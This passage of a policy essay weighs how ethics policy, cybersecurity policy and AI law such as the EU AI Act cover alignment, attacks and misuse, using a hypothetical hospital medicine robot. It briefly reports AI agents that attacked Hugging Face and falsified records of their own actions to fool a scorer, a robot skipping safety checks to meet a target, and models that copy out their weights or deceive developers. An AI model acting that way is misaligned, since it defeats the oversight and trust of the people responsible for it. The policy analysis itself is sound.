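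Cybersecurity's custom of secrecy is another reason for caution. Security researchers normally keep a flaw private until the developer has had time to fix it, because publishing it sooner would help attackers. This makes less sense for a robot that neglects distant wards. No attacker is waiting to exploit the problem, the patients have an interest in knowing about it, and a fix may depend on public debate about what the robot should do. Adopting cybersecurity's customs unchanged in Part B could keep some failures secret that ought to be public.

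Part B might also leave out most everyday harm. In their workshop slides, Raunak and Cihon proposed recommendations for misuse and malfunction with a focus on national security and public safety. That focus would clearly cover a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, but might not cover a single patient taking someone else's pills, an incident hospitals are far more likely to face.

None of this will be settled quickly. NIST's road map has no deadlines, and its scope may change in response to comments. The current version of SP 800-61 took a year to go from draft to final, and it replaced a version from 2012.

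## Placing the three areas under ethics policy

Security controls can stop the hospital robot from skipping checks, but they don't settle which ward it should serve first or how long a patient can reasonably wait. Questions like these are behind the argument for treating some AI risks as a matter of ethics policy:

1. Calling a system aligned requires a view of which aims are acceptable.
2. Security engineering doesn't supply that view.
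3. Ethics policy has ways to form such a view and contest it.
4. So alignment, at least, belongs partly under ethics policy.

Someone could reject the first premise by defining alignment as obedience to the operator. Engineers may find this convenient because they can test for obedience without settling moral questions. But by this definition, a robot that carries out its operator's secret plan to harm patients is aligned. Few people who want aligned AI would accept that, so they must already have some view of which aims are acceptable.

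The second premise is slightly too strong, because security engineering does protect some values, such as patients' privacy when it keeps their records confidential. But it protects whatever a system's owner wants protected, including an unfair delivery schedule. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) criticises cybersecurity frameworks for concentrating on assets and missing wider harms to people and society. It lists 66 types of harm and rates how directly each of 11 ethical theories condemns them. Physical and medical harm averages 2.91 out of 3, while digital and technological harm averages 1.64. These scores reflect the researchers' own reading of the theories, so they don't measure public opinion. A hospital could use the list to find harms that a security audit would miss, but not to decide how much delay is worth accepting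 to prevent one patient from getting the wrong pills.

The third premise is easier to defend because it is a modest claim. Impact assessments, consultations and review bodies let people propose aims and object to them, but they don't guarantee good answers. For example, a hospital could hold a consultation that the patients in its most distant ward are all too ill to attend.

### Whose values count

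Suppose the robot serves 40 patients near the pharmacy and 10 in a distant ward. If it serves the nearby patients first, they wait 10 minutes and the others wait 90, for an average of 26. If it alternates between the two groups, they wait 25 and 35 minutes, for an average of 27. A hospital that looks only at the average will choose the first schedule. A patient who didn't know which ward they would be in might well choose the second, which shortens the longest wait by 55 minutes and adds only one minute to the average. The two schedules can be equally secure, and the robot can follow either reliably.

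The developer, the hospital and the patients may want different things. The developer sells the same robot to many hospitals and may prefer cautious settings that reduce its legal risk. The hospital pays for the robot and knows its own wards. The patients suffer most if the robot makes a mistake, but they usually have no say in how it works.

Voting doesn't solve this problem. The 40 nearby patients would outvote the other ten, and with more than two options there may be no clear winner. Suppose the hospital prefers the fastest route, then equal waits, then having nurses carry urgent medicines. Patients prefer equal waits, then nurses, then the fastest route. Nurses prefer to carry urgent medicines themselves, then the fastest route, then equal waits. Whichever option the hospital picks, two of the three groups will prefer the same alternative.

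A sensible compromise is to give each group a different power. The developer can set limits that no customer may remove, such as the wristband check. The hospital can choose its priorities within those limits, and patients can challenge the result. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, supports giving patients this power. It counts everyone affected by an AI system, even indirectly, as a stakeholder, and says that people adversely affected should get enough information to challenge the system's output. But it doesn't specify whose view should prevail. The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, leaves conflicts between values to be settled case by case. This is frustrating for a hospital that wants an answer,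 but a global text can't account for local details such as the distance between a hospital's pharmacy and its wards.

### What the ethics texts say about security

Ethics texts have included security from early on. The OECD adopted its principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024, and UNESCO's 193 member states adopted theirs in November 2021. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, include "technical robustness and safety" among seven requirements. PANELFIT, a European project on the ethics and law of data, lists the four parts of this requirement, beginning with resilience to attack.

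| Text | Reliability and alignment | Attacks | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Systems should "function appropriately", and people should be able to override them | Systems should be "robust, secure and safe" | Safeguards should address "intentional misuse" |
| UNESCO | Avoid "unwanted harms" and keep people responsible | Avoid "vulnerabilities to attack" | States should work with researchers to prevent it |
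| European Commission's expert group | Accuracy, reliability, a fallback plan and human oversight | "Resilience to attack and security" | No separate requirement |

A hospital therefore can't claim to follow these texts if it ignores forged labels. But the texts are little help to its engineers, because "robust, secure and safe" describes a goal without explaining how to achieve it. The UK's cybersecurity code for AI is more specific about what developers should do.

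### Can principles be enforced?

Critics object that ethics principles are vague and that nobody enforces them. The OECD's principles say that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks. If a robot makes 1,000 medicine deliveries a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong, one patient a day receives the wrong medicine. Whether that is unreasonable may depend on how often nurses make the same mistake, and the principles don't give a limit. They also aren't legally binding. Governments that adhere to them make a political commitment, and the OECD expects them to do their best to honor it.

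Defenders of principles can reply that vague agreements may lead to binding rules. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, have endorsed the OECD's principles. These jurisdictions would have found it much harder to agree on a maximum error rate for hospital robots. Once governments have accepted a principle, there are several ways to give it more force.

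The EU expert group received more than 500 comments on the first draft of its guidelines, then turned the seven requirements into a list of questions for assessing AI systems. Organisations tried out the list between June and December 2019 and gave feedback through a survey and interviews. The group published a final version in July 2020. A hospital can use the list to check its robot, including the robot's resilience to attack. But the list is a voluntary self-assessment, and a careless supplier could give itself good marks. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* quotes the experts' warning that completing the pilot version "is not evidence of legal compliance".

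Companies can also set up review boards. Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns, had an AI ethics board that voted in 2022 against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Axon announced plans for such drones anyway, this time to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The board couldn't forbid anything, but the resignations made the disagreement public and embarrassing. A board whose members depend on the company for their income might have stayed quiet.

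Finally, legislators can write parts of an ethics text into law. In 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system to cover machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the EU's AI Act adopted this definition. The OECD says the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations also use it in their rules or guidance.

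A definition determines which systems a law covers. This one would cover the hospital robot's model but probably not a simple barcode scanner that follows fixed rules. But a definition doesn't oblige anyone to make a robot safe, so this is better evidence that the OECD's wording influences legislation than that its values do. A legislature had to enact the AI Act's binding duties. Principles could also delay a law if companies persuade legislators that voluntary codes are enough.

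The critics are right that these principles give a patient little protection today. The reply that principles can lead to law is plausible, and the AI Act gives it some support, but one borrowed definition can't show how often this happens.

### How well each area fits

Ethics policy is strongest at deciding what an AI system should aim to do. It gives the hospital a way to decide whether its robot should have an hourly target, and gives patients a way to object. Engineers still have to make the robot pursue the aim the hospital chooses, because choosing a good target doesn't prevent reward hacking.

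Ethics also bears on reliability. Suppose the robot misreads 0.1% of wristbands for most patients, but 4% for the one patient in 20 whose name contains characters it rarely saw in training. Its overall error rate is about 0.3%, which may look acceptable, but it is 40 times as likely to misread the wristbands of patients in the smaller group. An engineer can measure and reduce this difference, but deciding how large a difference is tolerable, and whether to use the robot before fixing the problem, requires a view about fairness.

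Ethics policy is poorly suited to dealing with attacks. An ethics committee has no special skill in finding a pattern of dots that makes a robot misread a label, and its disapproval won't deter an attacker. The committee can still help the hospital choose among defences. For example, a camera in the corridor might catch a forger, but managers could also use it to time nurses' breaks.

In some cases the attacker may have the better moral argument. Someone who wears patterned clothing to confuse face recognition at a peaceful protest is carrying out an evasion attack. A security engineer who looks only at the system would treat the clothing as a problem to fix. Under UNESCO's Recommendation, nobody should use AI for mass surveillance, so an ethics reviewer might well object to the use of face recognition instead.

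Protection against malicious use fits only partly under ethics policy. An ethics code won't stop an employee who plans to steal opioids, because the employee already knows that stealing is wrong. But it can guide a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Security specialists might estimate that publication would lead to ten more break-ins a year but would also let 300 clinics use the model without sending patient records to another company. These estimates would help, but the developer would still have to judge whether the trade-off is acceptable, particularly if the organisations that suffer the break-ins are not the ones that benefit.

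Ethics policy is also useful when the harmful use is legal. A government may legally use a reliable, well-protected system to track its opponents. A security team then has no attacker to catch, and the police may be operating the system. Principles about acceptable use at least give people grounds to object.

### Does security have to come first?

*Security‑First AI* points out that an attacker can manipulate even a system that its developers have carefully aligned with human values, so ethical safeguards may fail if the underlying system isn't secure. The paper's author works for a security company, but people without that interest have made a similar argument. SHERPA's *Security*, a recommendation from a European project on AI ethics, describes technical security as necessary for reliable AI and says it makes safeguards for ethics and human rights possible.

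For example, the hospital's ethics committee relies on the robot's logs to see how long each ward waits. If someone can alter the logs, the committee may approve a robot that neglects the distant ward. An insider or an AI agent could alter them, as well as an outsider. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some records of their own actions.

Security is therefore necessary for ethical oversight, but it need not always come first. Accurate logs don't help patients if nobody has the authority to change the schedule. Suppose attacks harm ten patients a year and a badly chosen delivery target harms 90. If the hospital finishes securing the robot before it reviews the target, it leaves the larger cause of harm in place during that time. If the numbers were reversed, it should start with security. In most hospitals, different people could do the two jobs at the same time.

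Security measures can also make a bad aim harder to correct. If the developer locks the delivery target to prevent tampering, a nurse may not be able to send the robot to a patient in severe pain. A safer design would let authorised staff override the target and would record who did so. The security team can build the override, but someone has to decide which staff may use it and for what reasons.

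### The British institute's change of name

People who care about fairness and rights have the opposite worry, that governments will neglect everything else once they treat AI as a security matter. The best-known test is the UK's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute, which Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025.

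The UK government said in its press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's new name reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported criticism from specialists including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI.

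Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee. He argued that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. His department would deal with bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination. He also wrote that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country could not safely ignore this.

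The government's claims are hard to reconcile. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But when the government launched the institute in November 2023, it listed bias and misinformation among the risks the institute would examine. The official scope therefore narrowed, even if the researchers' daily work stayed much the same.

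The change supports the worry about fairness more than the broader worry that a security label displaces work on everything except attacks. Malicious use gained a dedicated team, and Kyle's letter still covered misaligned models. The institute no longer covers bias, though other parts of the government do. We would need to compare budgets and results before and after the change to know whether work on fairness suffered overall. The case also does not show that the word "security" caused the narrower scope, since ministers chose the name and the scope together.

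Dividing the work this way could be efficient, because a team that tests whether models can help build biological weapons may have no expertise in discrimination. But the robot that misreads some patients' names 40 times as often as others' has a bias that causes physical harm, so it could go untested. A security institute might leave it to the fairness programme, which might lack the access or skills to test the model.

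### The divide between safety and ethics research

Researchers are divided along similar lines. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. About half came from the two main AI ethics conferences. The rest were safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 research groups and individuals. An AI model scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

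By these measures, 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged", though many of them mentioned the other field in passing. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side with little discussion of how they conflict, 59 tried to connect them critically, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack (1.48% against 0.34%), for example by arguing that fears about future catastrophes distract from present harms.

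The two fields overlap mostly on value alignment. About 31% of the papers that critically connect them discuss moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. These papers often apply a safety technique to an ethical question, such as using a method for training models on human preferences to ask whose preferences a model should learn. Papers that attack the other field also argue about value alignment, and some question whether anyone can combine conflicting values, like those of the hospital, its patients and its nurses, into a single target.

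Robustness is very different. About 20% of the disengaged papers address adversarial resilience, but none of the 59 that connect the fields critically or the 32 that are hostile to the other side do. This fits the argument that ethics policy has a natural role in choosing aims and a much smaller one in stopping attacks. It may also be a sign of neglect, because robustness measures can have ethical drawbacks that nobody studies.

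The headline figure calls for some caution because specialists in any field mostly write about their own subject, and the study doesn't compare this with other fields, such as how often cryptographers engage with research on network security. The scoring was also difficult. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their initial agreement with the AI model was moderate at best (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are less independent.

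They checked every paper that the model had first placed in one of the three rare groups, but only 100 of the roughly 3,360 it had called disengaged. Even if all 100 labels were correct, up to about 3% of the rest, or around 100 papers, could plausibly be mislabelled. That would still leave well over 90% of papers disengaged, so the main finding is secure. But the rare groups are so small that another 100 papers could considerably change the comparisons between them.

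Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't want the two fields to merge, since separate communities may notice different problems. They recommend that the fields work together on particular questions, including how one field's safeguards affect the other's concerns. They cite earlier research that found methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. At the hospital, a robot that rejects unusual labels to keep out forgeries might likewise make patients with unfamiliar names wait longer for their medicine.

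## AI-specific law and the division of responsibility

A hospital's security team can count the forgeries that a stricter label check blocks, and its ethics committee can ask about the delays it causes, but nobody has a duty to consider both. Legislators can create such a duty by writing rules for AI itself. The European Union has done this most thoroughly. Several American states have passed narrower laws, while the White House has only a voluntary agreement with six companies.

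### How the EU AI Act treats the three areas

The AI Act's main safety rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose, such as screening job applicants or helping to run a power grid. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that needs an independent safety assessment, such as a lift, and could hurt someone if they failed. The company that develops a system or sells it under its own name is the "provider". An organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, is the "deployer".

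Article 15 covers both accidents and attacks. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of "accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. "Robustness" here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as a smudged label. Cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, such as a forged label, and includes protection against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

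Joining the two makes it harder for a provider to fix one problem by quietly making the other worse. Suppose a manufacturer tightens the robot's label check, and the robot starts rejecting 3% of genuine labels instead of 0.2%. A hospital with 1,000 deliveries a day would then have 30 packages wrongly rejected each day instead of two. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. If the declared figure includes wrongly rejected labels, the hospital can see the effect of the stricter check before it buys the robot.

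But "appropriate" has no numerical threshold, and the technical standards that would give providers a definite target are late. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models.

Article 15 also leaves out much of alignment and malicious use. Its cybersecurity duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", which doesn't describe an employee with a valid account. Nor does the article cover an hourly delivery target, which is neither a fault nor an attack. Other articles come closer to covering these risks. They require providers to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to design systems that people can oversee. A provider that did this properly would ask what the robot does when it falls behind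 schedule.

#### General-purpose models

General-purpose models have separate rules. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the systemic risks. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. These duties have applied since August 2025 and concern all three areas.

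The EU AI Act defines a serious incident for AI systems but not for models, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) notes. Model developers therefore rely on Commission guidelines and a voluntary code of practice to decide what to report. The code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including an outsider stealing a model's weights or a model copying out its own weights, so the AI Office would receive reports of attacks and alignment failures through the same channel.

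It is less clear whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the Act mainly covers models that developers put on the market.

#### A ban that covers developers and users

The Act's newest rule addresses malicious use. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added this ban. Users break it if they use a system to make such material. Providers break it if they design a system for that purpose, or if their system foreseeably and repeatably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Providers have to expect simple jailbreaks, but not significant technical changes that users make to the system.

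The ban makes both the developer and the user responsible. This is unsettled in American law, where a developer's liability may end once a user bypasses its safeguards. But the ban works only because legislators could name the harmful output in advance. They couldn't, for example, ban accurate answers about when a hospital restocks its drug cabinet.

### The new dates and the Cyber Resilience Act

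The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports. It postponed Article 15 and the other main duties for high-risk systems because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to those in products. Systems already on sale by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

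The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital elements, whether or not they use AI. Manufacturers must design them securely, repair weaknesses and supply updates. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours to the national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

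A manufacturer of a high-risk AI product may have to meet the cybersecurity requirements of both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. To spare manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, the Omnibus repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk system that meets that Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's formal declaration covers it. The rule doesn't extend to accuracy or to resilience against faults, so the manufacturer still has to show, for example, that its robot can cope with smudged labels.

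### American state laws and the White House accord

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. California's took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It mainly addresses catastrophes, defined as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so harm to one patient who takes the wrong pills falls far below the threshold.

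Developers covered by the Californian law must publish a plan that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their models' weights from theft. It must also cover models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. There are four kinds of incident:

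- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, such as a model's help with a biological weapon, results in harm.
- A model deceives its developer to undermine controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

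All three areas are covered, but the thresholds for reporting are high. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the fourth kind could apply. They falsified records to fool a scorer, but it is debatable whether this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, so the attack might not have been reportable.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish plans, but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, though California requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

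The White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for audits but does not oblige companies to report incidents to the government. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator also checks it, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The monitoring is meant to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. The accord therefore addresses malicious use and alignment more clearly than attacks on the models themselves.

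The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It also doesn't specify what auditors should test. On 3 December, the companies and the White House agreed on some dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company should have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to judge whether the auditor, whom the company pays, is doing a good job.

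The federal position may change again soon. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February.

### Should one authority see every kind of failure?

Supporters of AI-specific law want an authority to receive reports of accidents, attacks and misuse. Their best evidence is Article 73 of the AI Act, under which the duty to report depends on the harm rather than the cause. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. They normally have 15 days, but ten if someone dies and two if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible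 disruption.

The Commission's draft guidance counts a longer hospital stay as serious harm to health. If a high-risk system sends a patient the wrong medicine and the patient has to stay three extra days, the provider must report it, whether the cause was a smudged label, a forged label or a check the system skipped.

A single agency that received all incident reports could find patterns that separate agencies would miss. Suppose the same model misdirects medicine once a year in each of 30 hospitals, and 10 hospitals report an attack, 12 a technical fault and 8 a staff error. If each type of report went to a different agency, each agency might see only a small, familiar problem. One agency with all 30 reports would see that the hospitals share a model.

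Critics can answer that the EU has not created such an authority. Each member state has its own market surveillance bodies, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some systems built on them, and incident response teams receive reports of attacks. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, since device regulators already receive reports of injuries. National authorities must notify the Commission of serious incidents, but this duty doesn't cover injuries reported under device law.

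Article 73 is also largely untested. It formally began to apply in August 2026, but it probably has little effect until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. It also leaves out near misses, such as the message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026, which had harmed nobody but would have been a valuable warning.

Supporters also argue that AI rules address risks that ordinary product laws don't. The Omnibus lists unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, bias and vulnerability to attack among these risks. An authority that checks lifts for worn cables has no standard for assessing a model that behaves differently after retraining. This is a good reason to write AI-specific requirements, but legislators can add them to existing product laws, as the EU has chosen to do for machinery.

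### Duplicate reports, scarce experts and old definitions

The most immediate objection is that companies will have to report the same event several times. The European Commission acknowledges in its draft guidance that reports under the AI Act may overlap with those required by data protection law, the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 (the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services such as hospitals), but it leaves the details for later. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), it asked the public for examples of how these duties interact.

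The AI Act already removes some duplicate reporting. If a system is high-risk because of its purpose and its provider has an equivalent reporting duty under other EU law, the Act requires the provider to report only on fundamental rights. But a company then has to know during an emergency which exception applies to it. A single form that goes to every relevant authority would save more work than another exception.

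Reporting rules can also interfere with repairs. After a serious incident, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Under the draft guidance, software updates and changes to settings or log files may count as such alterations. This can conflict with a security team's wish to fix the vulnerability immediately. The provider doesn't need the authorities' permission, which limits the conflict, but the team has to remember to inform them before it installs a patch.

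NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides presenting the Frontier Model Forum's work, advises governments against deadlines too short for thorough analysis and warns that a duty to report does not replace the ability to respond. The forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, so its objection to short deadlines is unsurprising. Article 73 largely meets that objection by accepting an incomplete first report. The warning about response is harder to dismiss, because an agency can do little with a report it receives within 24 hours if nobody there understands it.

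Few governments have enough people who understand AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, who agreed that the US government lacks independent capacity to test AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, supported the survey. In the EU, the Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

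The shortage of AI experts is a better argument against splitting them into many small teams than against AI-specific law. Opponents of a separate regime conclude from the shortage that governments should not create new agencies to compete for these experts, but existing agencies need them too. If a country has 60 experts and gives ten each to the regulators of medicines, machinery, finance, transport, energy and data, none of the six may have enough to test a leading model. A shared technical team could test models for all of them.

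Finally, legal definitions become outdated. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, the major AI regulations were written before companies began to deploy agents. Thresholds based on computing power may become outdated even faster. If better methods halved the calculations needed for a given level of ability each year, matching a model that now takes 10²⁶ calculations would take only about 6 × 10²⁴ after four years, below both the Californian and the European thresholds.

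Legislators can reply that they can update the rules. The Omnibus came less than two years after the AI Act entered into force. It clarified what counts as a safety component, added new bans and put agents on the list of technologies that independent assessors can apply to assess. California requires annual recommendations on whether to change its definitions. But revision also has a downside, since the Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules before most companies had ever had to follow them.

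These objections seem stronger against separate agencies than against separate requirements. Legislators can write the requirements for AI once and let the authorities that already deal with lifts or network attacks enforce them, with shared technical help.

### Who is responsible for what

The table shows how responsibility is divided in the EU. "Law" marks a binding rule, including one that doesn't apply yet. "Voluntary" marks guidance, and "inference" marks the author's own conclusion.

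| Area | Who must prevent the harm | Which test applies | Who receives an incident report | Which policy fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable and value-aligned systems | Provider of a high-risk system (law); deployer, for the targets it sets (inference) | Declared accuracy (law); review of whether the target is right (inference) | Market surveillance authority, after serious harm (law) | AI-specific law, with ethics policy for choosing aims (inference) |
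| Robustness against attacks | Provider of a high-risk system and manufacturer of a digital product (law) | Security testing under the European Standard (voluntary); attacks that adapt to the defences (inference) | Incident response team and ENISA (law); also the market surveillance authority, after serious harm (law) | Cybersecurity policy (inference) |
| Malicious use | The user, and developers of models with systemic risk (law) | Comparison with what attackers could already do (voluntary, from NIST's draft) | AI Office, for serious incidents with those models (law); otherwise the police (inference) | Cybersecurity policy for digital attacks; policing and physical security for the rest (inference) |

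#### The hospital robot in the European Union

The robot that carries medicines is probably machinery. If so, the Omnibus changes its position considerably, because it moved machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's main duties apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. (The draft guidance of 2025 still treats machinery as subject to Article 73, so it is out of date on this point.)

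Even then, the new requirements will cover the robot only if it is high-risk, which means that its AI system must be a safety component and the machine must need an independent assessment. An AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health, but not if it is used solely for efficiency or convenience. A robot that can give patients the wrong pills plainly endangers health, even if its manufacturer presents it as a convenience. Whether it needs an independent assessment depends on its design.

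Suppose first that the robot skips wristband checks to meet its hourly target, and a patient is hurt. General product law already requires the manufacturer to sell a safe machine, but the AI-specific duties are missing until 2028, and some may still be missing afterwards. The Commission must carry over the AI Act's rules on accuracy, oversight, monitoring by the provider and incident reports. It doesn't have to carry over the deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident, although the manufacturer may depend on the hospital to find out. If the hospital chose the target itself, these rules don't clearly require anyone to review it.

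A forged label creates the opposite problem, because it can trigger several separate reports. The manufacturer must warn the response team and ENISA within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a weakness in its product. If the incident is significant, NIS2 also requires the hospital to send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. If the forger also obtained patients' records, the hospital generally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. From August 2028, the manufacturer may also have to report an injury to the market surveillance authority.

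Some of this duplication is useful because the manufacturer and the hospital know different things. But the two early warnings may go to the same response team, and they help most if someone there notices that they describe the same attack.

The employee who plans an opioid theft triggers none of these reports, because the model has no flaw and one theft is far too small to count as a systemic risk. The hospital would call the police. AI reporting rules probably don't need to cover such cases, since the developer would have little to fix.
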